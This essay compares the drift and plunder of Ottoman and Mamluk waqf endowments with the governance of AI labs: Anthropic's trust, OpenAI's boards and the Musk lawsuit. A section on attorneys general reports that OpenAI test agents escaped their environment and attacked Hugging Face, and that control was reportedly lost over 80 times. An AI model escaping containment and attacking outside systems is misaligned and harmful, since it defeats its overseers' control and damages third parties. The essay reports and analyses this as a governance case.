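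An earlier attempt to control the growth had not lasted. By 1663 Mehmed's waqf had so many extra employees that they were quarrelling over the meat. The sultan ordered an inquiry, and the judge of Istanbul went through the added posts, decided which ones the waqf needed, and replaced the meat with a cash allowance. Yet by 1702 the waqf was paying for another set of added posts, and the sultan ordered a new audit.

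Some of the recipients had no obvious duties. The register of Mehmed's waqf lists 39 people under the heading of vacant posts as reciters of prayers, but assigns them no particular prayers. Most people in such posts received between 5 and 20 akçe a day, but one, Abuzer Çelebi, received 100. The trustee who ran the whole waqf earned 52, and a cook earned between 4 and 6. The trustee of Selim's waqf had also gained from the additions, since 15 of his 85 akçe a day were outside the deed.

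Some surplus income also went to well-connected people. Ottoman waqfs commonly used their surpluses to pay stipends to retired staff, widows, clergy and people in need. In 1628–30 Selim's waqf paid such stipends to 101 women, most of whom received 10 akçe a day, and to 44 religious scholars. But its largest stipend, 130 akçe a day, went to Abdullah Efendi, who belonged to a group made up of senior judges and the children of judges and scholars. That was more than the 24 members of the waqf's college received in total, which was 111 akçe a day.

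Drift could also begin early. Mehmed died in 1481, and by 1489 two professors at his colleges were drawing 80 akçe a day and a third was drawing 60, though the deed allowed only 50.

Karademir considers the causes of this growth unclear. The historian Ömer Barkan suggested that waqfs took on staff in the seventeenth century because of unemployment. Some of the new staff were probably needed, since the three waqfs had taken over smaller colleges and mosques, and mosques had begun to employ public lecturers. The founders' core instructions survived. In 1702, for example, the professors and students of Süleyman's colleges received exactly what his deed had specified nearly a century and a half earlier. On this evidence, trustees rarely cancelled what the founder had ordered, but they added to it until the founder's own provisions accounted for less than half of the payroll.

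Higher officials were also involved. Mehmed had put his waqf under the supervision of his grand viziers, and later sultans copied him. The central offices approved leases and major repairs, and staff increases often came with a decree from the sultan. Trustees of imperial waqfs who did well moved on to larger and more prestigious ones, so an ambitious trustee had little reason to refuse a post for someone's client. The law alone cannot explain why the Istanbul payrolls grew, because the Jerusalem trustee who refused to hire a money changer in 1789 worked under the same law. Patronage from above is the likelier reason.

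### Profiting without breaking the deed

A trustee could also benefit himself while following every instruction. Founders of cash waqfs often fixed the interest rate the trustee could charge, so that the income would always cover a known expense. When market rates rose above the fixed rate, borrowing from the waqf became cheaper than borrowing elsewhere, and the trustee chose the borrowers.

Kuran, drawing on research by the economic historian Murat Çizakça, reports that trustees in eighteenth-century Bursa, in north-western Turkey, borrowed from their own waqfs and lent the money to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul, where rates were higher. Suppose that a waqf lends its trustee 1,000 akçe at 10 percent a year and he lends it out at 15. The waqf receives the 100 akçe that its founder expected, and the school it supports can still pay its teacher. The trustee keeps 50 every year. If the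 deed had let the waqf charge the market rate, the school would have had the extra 50.

Trustees borrowed from their own waqfs often enough that Cizakca's *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited*, a study of Bursa's registers from 1555 to 1823, treats them as a distinct class of borrowers. An auditor who only compared the accounts with the deed would have found nothing wrong, but over time the trustee could become the waqf's main beneficiary.

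### Algiers and Edirne

The best-documented case of a well-run waqf is the endowment for Mecca and Medina in Algiers. Hoexter's *Endowments, rulers, and community* follows it from the late seventeenth century to the French conquest of 1830. The endowment had barely existed two hundred years before the conquest, but by then it managed nearly 1,750 properties, according to the book's catalogue summary.

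Most of the property of Algiers' endowment for the poor of Mecca and Medina came from family waqfs whose founders had named those poor as the final beneficiaries. According to Çilingir's (2011) review of Hoexter's book, Hoexter found that most of the city's family waqfs eventually passed to the endowment, because epidemics, famine and infant deaths ended so many families. Historians have often treated such clauses as a formality. While it waited for this property, the endowment's trustees bought more, and they received bequests and gifts from corsairs, who donated part of their captured goods, including Christian slaves.

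The endowment had four trustees. Two came from the janissaries, the Ottoman soldiers stationed in Algiers, and two from the local population. Each group had its own representatives because the soldiers mostly followed one school of Islamic law and the local people another. The janissary commanders proposed candidates, and the governor sent from Istanbul made the final choice. In the eighteenth century, power moved from the janissaries to local rulers, and the right to propose trustees passed to the local side. By the 1730s one of the local trustees ranked above the others, and later a single official ran the endowment.

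Hoexter found that caravans carrying the alms for Mecca and Medina continued to leave Algiers at set times, with great care and ceremony, even after changes that should have led trustees to drift from the founder's purpose. The method of succession had changed, politicians controlled it, and the trustees who could check one another had disappeared. Trustees in Algiers also rarely exchanged property for money, though critics of waqfs often describe exchanges as a way for trustees to pocket cash from land. They usually took another property instead, and it generally produced more income than the old one.

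The endowment also came to manage waqfs for mosques and for the city's own poor, make interest-free loans, keep valuables for local people and help pay for public projects. These additions look less like drift than those in Istanbul, because founders and officials placed other waqfs under the endowment out of trust in its management, and those waqfs brought their own property with them. The alms for the holy cities continued alongside the new work. Clancy-Smith, another reviewer of the book, says Hoexter found a "constant dialogue" between the jurists' reading of the law and the changing needs of the community, rather than neglect or rigidity. She also points out that local rulers had a political interest in the endowment, which they modelled on the sultan's own foundation as part of their effort to gain independence from Istanbul.

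That interest probably helps explain why the trustees performed well. The endowment's prestige was useful to the rulers, and its growth depended on founders continuing to choose it. A trustee who let the caravan fail would have damaged both the prestige and the growth.

There is similar evidence from Edirne, in the Balkans. Orbay's *Financial Structure and Development of the Waqf of Muraddiye in Edirne (1598-1647)* found that a large waqf kept up its charitable services through bad harvests and rising grain prices, and that its financial difficulties were brief. *Sultan Murad II’s Waqf of Câmi‘-i Şerîf and Dârü’l-Hadîs in Edirne (1592-1607)* likewise found no sign of an interruption in the accounts of another of the city's great endowments. These studies are better evidence of solvency than of loyalty to the founder, since a waqf could remain solvent while its payroll filled up with other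 people's clients. In Bursa, Haim Gerber found few family waqfs among the new foundations of the seventeenth century, and only one of them was large. Trustees there therefore had less opportunity to favour their own relatives, which was one of the most common motives for drift.

Nobody knows how typical any of these cases were. Singer (2001), in another review of Hoexter's book, wrote that the bad reputation of waqfs rested on accusations that were "not well-substantiated", and that only one earlier book had followed a single endowment over several centuries. Most studies relied on founding deeds or on a snapshot from a later, declining period. Some of the most detailed records also came from auditors, who usually arrived after somebody had complained.

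### Who has served on Anthropic's trust

The table below lists every change in the trust's membership since Anthropic announced the first five trustees.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zachary Robinson are the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
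| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Shah is the only one of the first five trustees who remains. The trust has not had all five seats filled since December 2023, and for more than a year after Christiano left it had only three members.

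Anthropic's trust lacks several of the conditions that let waqf trustees drift. It has no income of its own, so there is no surplus to turn into salaries, and it has no property to lease to a friend. Trustees cannot leave their seats to their children. The founders are also alive and work at the company that the trust supervises. Ottoman trustees drifted because the founder was no longer there to object, whereas Anthropic's trustees are more likely to drift by agreeing too easily with founders who are consulted about new trustees and know far more about the company than the trustees do.

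Cuéllar's departure is the most worrying episode. He is a former justice of the California Supreme Court who served on the trust for about seven months. He left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who might later take a senior job there has a reason to be agreeable, much as an Ottoman trustee hoping for a larger waqf had a reason to please the officials above him. Barring former trustees from working for Anthropic for several years would remove much of this problem with few drawbacks.

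The trust has also been slow to appoint directors, which is its main power. It named its first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. By 7 October 2026, when loops listed the board, the trust's appointees were Hastings and two newer directors, Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Kreps was no longer listed. Because its fourth seat was still empty, the trust lacked its board majority for months while Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and amended its certificate of incorporation. There is no evidence that a fourth director would have voted differently, but a trust that exists to hold a majority ought to fill an empty seat urgently.

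### Has the trust lost its focus on AI safety?

Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Changes in the trust's membership support his view. When Anthropic announced the trustees in 2023, it described them as people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, the safety specialist, had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation research institute, had worked for years on risks from emerging technologies. Both left within eight months of the announcement. Christiano took a job with the US government's AI Safety Institute, and nobody with a similar background has replaced him.

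In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. By July Anthropic described them as chosen for expertise "across a wide range of areas". Each appointment looks reasonable by itself. Drift usually happens this way, without anyone having to decide that the trust should stop being about AI safety.

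The appointments may also have served the company's own needs, because a famous trustee can reassure investors without improving the trust's understanding of the technology. Bernanke joined a few months before the share offering, and 杨's *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益* suggested that Anthropic might be using his appointment to signal sound governance to investors. Stan's (2026) *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* called him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still questioned.

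Anthropic and its trustees have a serious case for choosing trustees from a range of fields. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic argued that advanced AI would affect global health, international security and society as a whole, and Shah said that the trust needed leaders who understood competition between nations. Bernanke studied financial crises and then managed one, so he has made decisions about a rare disaster with poor information. Stubbs belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and he has written about whether researchers can reproduce results obtained with AI. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which calls for judgement about people more than skill in training models. AI specialists are also few, and many work for AI companies or for the governments that regulate those companies.

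These arguments justify a mixed trust, but not one without any specialist in AI safety. The trustees' hardest question may be whether to believe the company's executives when they call a new model safe enough to release. A good economist or astrophysicist can notice a weak argument, but spotting what a safety test has left out usually takes someone who has designed such tests and does not depend on Anthropic for a salary. Giving such specialists one or two of the five seats would be enough, and one seat was still vacant when Stubbs joined. The trustees' choice for that seat will be good evidence about which view is right.

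The trust's decisions would also be evidence, but almost none are public. Shortly before the offering, Bilanz called the trust opaque. No public account describes the trust blocking or forcing a decision, and its known acts are the appointments of trustees and directors. It may have changed the company's plans in private conversations, and executives may have dropped some plans because they expected the trustees to object. Outsiders can't tell whether the trust has had this kind of influence or none. The trustees could settle this by publishing a yearly account of the advice they gave and how the company responded.

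### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Drift at OpenAI has a simpler cause, which is that most of the supervisors are also the people they supervise. When the recapitalization took effect in October 2025, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general required a second director who is not on the Group's board, but six of eight directors could still serve on both.

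Directors who have approved a product launch for the company will seldom conclude, on the Foundation's board, that they were wrong to approve it. Over the years they are likely to reinterpret the Foundation's mission to fit whatever the company is doing, even if none of them acts in bad faith.

In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, adding the kind of expertise that Anthropic's trust had lost. His appointment makes it more likely that somebody will notice a technical problem, but it reduces the overlap only if he stays off the company's board.

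The Foundation is also more exposed than Anthropic's trust to the kind of drift that the Istanbul payrolls show. Its stake in the company will give it large sums to hand out, and recipients come to rely on grants. A foundation whose programmes depend on the share price has a reason to protect that price. Anthropic's trustees have nothing to hand out, so they don't face this pressure.

### The "amoral drift" argument

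The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for what can happen when a company's stockholders care about something besides money, such as pollution. A buyer who plans to run the company purely for profit offers a high price for the shares. Each small stockholder knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, so each sells, and the company goes to an owner whom most of them might have rejected in a vote.

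*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a student note published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that giving control to people committed to a mission does not protect a lab from those whose money, computing power or labour it depends on. Its main example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The directors had not drifted from their purpose, but the people the company depended on reversed their decision.

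Waqf trustees lost sight of the founder's purpose because nobody pressed them to keep to it. A lab's trustees, by contrast, may remember the purpose and still fail to uphold it. That problem is harder to fix, because choosing better trustees would not help.

Nobody can gain control of Anthropic by buying its public shares, because of the votes reserved for the co-founders and the trust. This closes the takeover route that Hart and Zingales described, but it does not deal with employees or suppliers. Employees who joined for the mission could defend it against a chief executive who abandoned safety, but this becomes less likely as Anthropic hires thousands of people for ordinary commercial reasons and employees' wealth comes to depend on the share price.

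Competition may be the strongest pressure, and neither reply addresses it. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow development without the rest of the industry. But he thinks the S-1, which is written for investors, understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

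The Algiers endowment suggests a better reply, because its trustees also answered to powerful people with aims of their own. They kept to their purpose for generations, and one likely reason is that everyone in the city could check their work by seeing whether the caravan left for Mecca. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can check as easily whether the trustees are doing their job, so an employee, investor or rival who pushes a lab away from its mission runs little risk that the public will notice.

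## Who could stop a corrupt trustee?

A trustee who stole from a waqf had broken the deed, and the judge could dismiss him. Under the Hanafi school of law, which the Ottomans followed, the judge had to remove a dishonest trustee even if the founder had written that nobody could. But plunder usually took the form of a lease, a payroll entry or a court ruling, so the waqf could lose its property while its paperwork stayed in order.

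### How trustees plundered waqfs

Leases were the least conspicuous way for a trustee to profit corruptly. Hanafi jurists required trustees to charge the market rent and, unless the deed allowed longer terms, limited leases to one year for buildings and three for farmland. They feared that a tenant who stayed for decades would come to be regarded as the owner. Trustees evaded the limit by signing several consecutive leases at once. For example, a trustee might let a shop with a market rent of 100 dinars a year for 40, over thirty years, in return for a private gift of 300. The waqf would lose 1,800 dinars, and the tenant would gain 1,500 after the gift. The accounts would look normal because the tenant paid the agreed rent on time.

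Long leases also had honest uses, which made the corrupt ones harder to spot. Fires repeatedly destroyed parts of Istanbul, and many waqfs there could not afford to rebuild. Their trustees leased the plots to tenants who paid a large sum at the start and then a small yearly rent, and who could pass the lease to their children. This got the shops rebuilt, but inflation gradually made the rent almost worthless.

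Some trustees also invented posts for friends or clients, as the Istanbul payrolls of 1702 suggest. Others stopped maintaining the buildings. Jurists held that repairs came before every other expense, even if the deed did not mention them, because a waqf that lost its property could not serve its purpose. A trustee who skipped repairs had more money to hand out for several years, so the beneficiaries had no reason to complain. Once the building was falling down, he could ask a judge to declare it worthless, then sell it cheaply to someone he knew.

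A waqf could lose a whole property at once through an exchange (istibdal). Exchanges were meant for property that no longer earned anything, and the law required the waqf to receive something better. A corrupt trustee needed only witnesses who would falsely swear that a building earned nothing, and a judge who would believe them.

### The exchanges of Jamal al-Din

The best-known case comes from Cairo in the early fifteenth century, when the Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt and Syria. Jamal al-Din Yusuf was the ustadar, the official who ran the household and estates of Sultan Faraj, and became one of the most powerful men in the country. The historian al-Maqrizi, who lived in Cairo at the time and had managed a hospital's endowment in Damascus, described Jamal al-Din's methods in a long survey of Cairo's buildings.

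Cairo had four chief judges, one for each school of Sunni law, and the Hanafi school was the most willing to let a waqf exchange its property. When Jamal al-Din wanted a building that belonged to a waqf, he produced two witnesses who testified that it endangered neighbours and passers-by and that the waqf would do better with another property. The Hanafi chief judge, Ibn al-Adim, then approved the exchange. Al-Maqrizi wrote that Jamal al-Din acquired palaces and great houses in good condition this way.

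According to al-Maqrizi, other people copied him, and anyone who wanted to buy or sell waqf property went to the same judge with money or influence. Judges of the Shafi'i school, which hardly ever allowed exchanges, used a different method. Witnesses swore that a building was dangerous and that the waqf would gain by selling it for its materials, and the judge authorised its sale as rubble.

Jamal al-Din used some of his gains to found a college, which still stands in Cairo. He acquired the land from a waqf that supported some tombs, in exchange for farmland at Giza. He bought the college's doors, windows, Qur'ans and books from an older royal college for a small fraction of their value.

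Sultan Faraj had Jamal al-Din killed in 1409 and seized his property, including the land at Giza. Faraj said that this had been state land and that he had never authorised its transfer. A jurist then gave the opinion that Jamal al-Din had never properly owned the college's site, so his endowment of the building was void and it had remained his private property until he died. Valuers priced the building at 12,000 dinars. The sultan's men delivered the money to Jamal al-Din's children, who sold Faraj the building, and Faraj then took the money back. A Hanafi judge approved a new exchange for the land, and Faraj endowed the college again under his own name. After Faraj's death, another Hanafi judge returned the endowments to Jamal al-Din's family, in a ruling that al-Maqrizi also considered improper.

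Al-Maqrizi despised the officials of Faraj's reign and blamed them for much of Egypt's decline, so his account of their motives deserves some caution. His description of the legal steps is more credible because it is specific. The sultan who punished the plunderer also used witnesses, a valuation and a judge's approval.

### Why the controls failed

Under Islamic law, founders could register the waqf's deed in court, trustees had to account for the income, beneficiaries could complain, and the judge could dismiss a trustee. Rulers also added their own inspectors. Each control worked against some kinds of dishonesty, but nearly all depended on the judge.

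Registration protected a waqf against a trustee who hid or destroyed the deed, because the court had a copy of the list of properties. It did not protect against a corrupt exchange of those properties, because the judge who approved the exchange also recorded it, and the new entry replaced the old one.

An auditor could tell from the accounts that a trustee had collected 100 dinars and spent only 80, but to tell that he should have collected 200, the auditor had to know the market rent of each property. In a small town, the people who knew the market rents were often the tenants, who benefited from paying less.

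Beneficiaries noticed quickly when their bread or stipends stopped, and they could petition the judge or even the sultan. But the trustee's staff depended on him for their jobs, and the poor rarely knew what the endowment owned. Beneficiaries could therefore catch a trustee who withheld their payments more easily than one who was ruining property that later generations would need.

Only the judge remained, and he had little independence. The sultan appointed and dismissed the chief judges of Cairo, and by Jamal al-Din's time candidates often paid for the office and had to recover the cost. Many judges also held paid posts in waqfs, as trustees or as professors in the colleges. Ottoman judges collected fees for reviewing accounts, so they had a reason to keep trustees coming back and little reason to find fault.

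From the late sixteenth century, the Ottoman palace supervised many large waqfs directly, and its officials could remove a local trustee whom the local judge was afraid to touch. They were much less effective against a courtier, because they answered to the same palace. Even after the 1663 inquiry into Mehmed II's waqf, a new set of extra posts appeared within forty years.

Kuran adds that strict rules helped hide corruption. Trustees who needed to adapt a waqf often had no fully legal way to do it, so generations of honest officials relied on ambiguous deeds and creative rulings, which weakened respect for the law and made rule-breaking seem normal. An honest trustee who wanted to replace a collapsed building had to find witnesses and a willing judge, just as Jamal al-Din did, so people could not easily tell honest trustees from corrupt ones. Rules that leave honest trustees no lawful way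 to act therefore make it harder to catch dishonest ones.

### Who may sue under the common law

Islamic law gave the judge the job of policing trustees, which the common law divides among several people. A judge there decides the case, but someone else has to bring it. For charitable trusts, that has traditionally been the attorney general, who takes no salary from the charity. Charities must also file yearly accounts, which in the United States anyone can read.

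This system's weakness is that it depends on one busy official, the attorney general. Until 1964, nobody else in California could enforce a charitable trust. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let a minority of a medical college's trustees sue the majority over the college's change from osteopathy to conventional medicine. It did so partly because leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical. The court allowed suits by anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in a trust, such as a fellow trustee, but not by the general public, to protect charities from harassment.

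Courts later extended this right to founders and donors. In a 2005 case, a donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the terms. UCLA failed to hire a qualified surgeon, and the court let the donor sue. Since 2012, the American Law Institute's restatement of trust law, a summary that judges often follow, has listed five kinds of people who may enforce a charitable trust: public officials, co-trustees, successor trustees, founders, and others with a special interest.

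Under these rules, more people can challenge a corrupt trustee than could in Cairo, so bribing one of them does not silence the others. But public officials may have other priorities, co-trustees may be the trustee's friends, and founders die. Donors to a large charity usually give to its general funds, which creates no separate trust they could enforce.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The largest test of a founder's right to sue was Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, claiming that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit that was meant to share its research into a closed, profit-making business.

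In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's request for a ruling in its favour without a trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She held that Musk could sue both as a founder of the trust and because of his special interest in it. OpenAI argued that he had given up any rights by donating through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can recommend which charities receive it. The judge replied that barring him from suing for this reason would leave no one to enforce a large share of charitable gifts.

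Musk also had to prove that there was a trust to enforce. A gift to a charity creates a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and publish its technology openly. OpenAI said he had simply given money to support its mission. The judge found enough evidence on each side to require a trial.

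Some of that evidence was damaging to OpenAI. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding it unless the others committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted to. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property there. The nonprofit was to share in the remaining profits only after investors had received more than $250 billion. Other evidence helped OpenAI, showing that Musk had himself proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, and that he had not replied when Altman sent him drafts of the plan for the subsidiary in 2018 and 2019.

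The jury never weighed these facts because it found that Musk had sued too late. Nine jurors reached that verdict in less than two hours after a three-week trial in Oakland, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had asked the court to send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, Fortune (2026) reported. He said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That court does not appear to have ruled yet.

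The time limit for suing was three years, so Musk would lose if he knew or should have known of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to his suspicions in 2017 and to the public launch of the subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not understand how far it had gone until 2023. His argument failed, but gradual change in a charity is hard to challenge in court. No single step may seem worth a lawsuit, and by the time the whole change is obvious, the first steps are too old to challenge.

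Ottoman law dealt with this better. Most claims expired after fifteen years, but a trustee had thirty-six to recover a waqf's property, because losses from a perpetual endowment are often discovered late. California also gives its attorney general much longer than Musk had, ten years, to enforce a charitable trust, so the state could still challenge the 2019 transfers. It is unlikely to, because Attorney General Rob Bonta negotiated the terms of the 2025 recapitalization and would be questioning a structure he had accepted.

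The court had also narrowed what Musk could ask for. Three of his original 26 claims were on behalf of the nonprofit itself, and OpenAI (2026) noted in a filing before the trial that the judge had dismissed them because Musk had no standing to recover money for the organisation. A founder could therefore enforce the terms of his own gifts but could not sue on behalf of the charity itself. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concluded that the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk was an unusually strong plaintiff because he had a fortune to spend on lawyers and a record of his gifts, but he also owned a competing AI business and would have gained from OpenAI's defeat.

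### The attorneys general and the Hugging Face attack

The attorneys general faced their own test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

Several states responded by subpoenaing OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, after a coalition of states had written to the company demanding an explanation. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware served one a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe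 of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta then sued on 15 November. He alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape, removed safeguards during testing, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

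The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. But the case heading lists only California's unfair-competition law and a section of its civil code on public nuisances, neither of which is a charity law. Bonta could have used both against a company with no charitable parent, including Anthropic.

This choice makes sense because the agents harmed outsiders, and nuisance law lets a court order a company to stop a danger to the public without deciding whether anybody betrayed a charitable mission. A charity case would have to show that the Foundation's directors failed in their duty, and its remedies, such as removal, would apply to the directors rather than directly to how the company runs its tests. Bonta may also bring a charity case later.

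Still, the suit suggests that charity supervision has so far added little to a state's ordinary powers. Alabama, which has no special authority over the Foundation, issued its subpoena before California did. The 2025 terms required OpenAI to tell the attorneys general about significant changes in its governance, but a year after accepting the new structure, Bonta still did not have the information he wanted about safety. He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

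The complaint also refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI". Lawsuits often do this, but it is awkward here because the Foundation's safety committee exists to check the company. Either the committee knew about the earlier escapes and did nothing, in which case the Foundation failed as a supervisor, or the company hid them from the committee. A charity case would depend on which of these happened, but a nuisance case can succeed without settling the question.

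The attorneys general nevertheless investigated OpenAI, a rich and politically important organisation whose restructuring they had approved, and one of them took it to court. No judge in Cairo did the same to Jamal al-Din while he held power. The attorneys general could act because they do not depend on OpenAI for their positions.

### Who can enforce Anthropic's trust?

The LTBT has no income to steal, so a corrupt trustee could sell only his vote, which helps choose most of the directors of a company that was worth over a trillion dollars at its offer price. An investor might want a director who will not ask about safety, and a government might want one who will approve a contract. The bribe could be a job, a large donation or an introduction, none of which would appear in the trust's accounts.

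The main protection against a corrupt trustee is the other trustees, who can decline to re-elect him when his one-year term ends. Outside the trust, only Anthropic and certain large, long-standing stockholders can enforce its terms, according to the 2023 account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They can act only when trustees break those terms, so they cannot overrule a decision just because they dislike it.

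Whether the trust's enforcers would act depends on whom the corruption helps. If a rival company bribed the trustees to elect incompetent directors, Anthropic and its stockholders would have strong reason to sue. If the trustees became too friendly with Anthropic's executives and stopped asking hard questions, the company would be content and most investors would not mind. The enforcers are therefore nearly useless against trustees who please the company. Jamal al-Din's victims faced a similar problem, because the people with the power to object were the ones who benefited from the exchanges.

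The trust's stated purpose makes this worse. According to the 2023 account, trustees must ensure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. A stockholder who sued could argue that the trustees had neglected profit, but nobody with standing has an equally strong reason to argue that they had neglected the mission.

Trustees also need information to catch misconduct at the company. Formally, they can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse a request in order to protect confidential customer information, or when the cost or effort would be clearly unreasonable. These exceptions are sensible, but the company first decides whether they apply, and trustees who disagree would have to sue or replace directors to get the information.

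A good remedy would be to name an outside enforcer in the trust agreement, such as a university or a retired judge, with no stake in the company and a budget that Anthropic could not cut. Letting any member of the public enforce the trust would be worse, because rivals would sue and Anthropic would spend its time in court. Delaware's law on purpose trusts lets the agreement specify who may enforce the trust, and Anthropic chose itself and its stockholders.

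### What "financially disinterested" covers

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described the trustees as "financially disinterested". By July 2026, when Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic was describing them more specifically as independent of management and investors and holding no equity.

That rule removes the most obvious conflict, since a trustee with shares would profit from a release that raised the share price. It does not by itself address the prospect of a job at Anthropic. Cuéllar held no equity as a trustee before he went to work there. It also may not cover shares in companies that benefit when Anthropic does well, such as its cloud suppliers Amazon and Google.

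Donations may be the largest gap. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged gifts worth more than $110 billion at the offer price, on top of the stock in the company's Public Benefit Fund. Two of the trustees, Shah and Fontaine, lead a global health charity and a national security think tank, and both kinds of organisation depend on donations. Nothing suggests that either trustee has acted improperly or that the co-founders have used gifts to influence them. But a trustee whose organisation hopes for a grant from the people he supervises has a financial interest, even if he owns no shares. A judge who held a paid post in the waqfs he was supposed to supervise was in a similar position.

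Anthropic could close the gap by barring gifts from the company, its fund and its co-founders to any organisation that a trustee leads, during the trustee's service and for a few years afterwards. Some good charities would lose money, and their leaders might be less willing to serve, which would hurt the trust if it needs people who have run mission-driven organisations. Publishing every such gift would be a weaker safeguard with smaller drawbacks.

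### Three years of an unpublished deed

To accuse a trustee of breaking the rules, people have to know the rules. A waqf deed in the court register gave them a text to cite. Beneficiaries could learn how much soup they were due, and a new trustee could find out which shops his predecessor had lost. The LTBT operated for three years without a comparable public document. Bilanz still described its terms as undisclosed four days before Anthropic published the trust agreement in October 2026. Earlier that month, loops had pointed out that the trust did not have to make any public filings.

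The secrecy hid how large a majority of stockholders was needed to amend the trust. It also protected trustees, because outsiders could not have recognised a breach. Anthropic published the agreement when it sold shares to the public, which requires companies to disclose their important contracts. If the company had stayed private, the terms could have stayed secret indefinitely.

Accounts can show how trustees have used the powers set out in a published deed. Anthropic has taken a step towards such accounts with its first public benefit report, which it plans to repeat every year. In the report, Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress on subjects such as AI safety and the sharing of AI's benefits, and the trust adds a two-page commentary at the end. In a waqf, the trustee wrote the accounts and the supervisor examined them. Similarly, the company wrote this report and the trust examined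 it, so it can help the public judge the company. To judge the trustees, the public would need a yearly account from them, covering their advice to the company, whom they had considered as directors, what information the company had refused them, and which of their own interests had required them to step aside.

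## What happened when the founder's instructions went out of date?

Muslim jurists had a maxim that a founder's stipulation is like the text of the Lawgiver, binding people as scripture does. According to *The Sanctity of the Waqif Conditions in Light of the Sharia Texts* (Ibrahim, Abdullah and Rosele, 2020), the maxim obliged trustees to follow the founder's conditions without changing them and to respect what the founder had wanted. A trustee who thought of a better use for the income had no right to adopt it. Some founders added a religious warning. Turkey's General Directorate of Foundations reproduces one that forbids any believer, sultan or commoner, to change or cancel any of the waqf's conditions.

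The modern jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi, whom Ibrahim and colleagues quote, complained of founders whose conditions excluded married men, paid for tombs, or gave to the rich instead of the poor. Jurists of the Hanbali school enforced any condition that religious law permitted, even if it had no religious merit.

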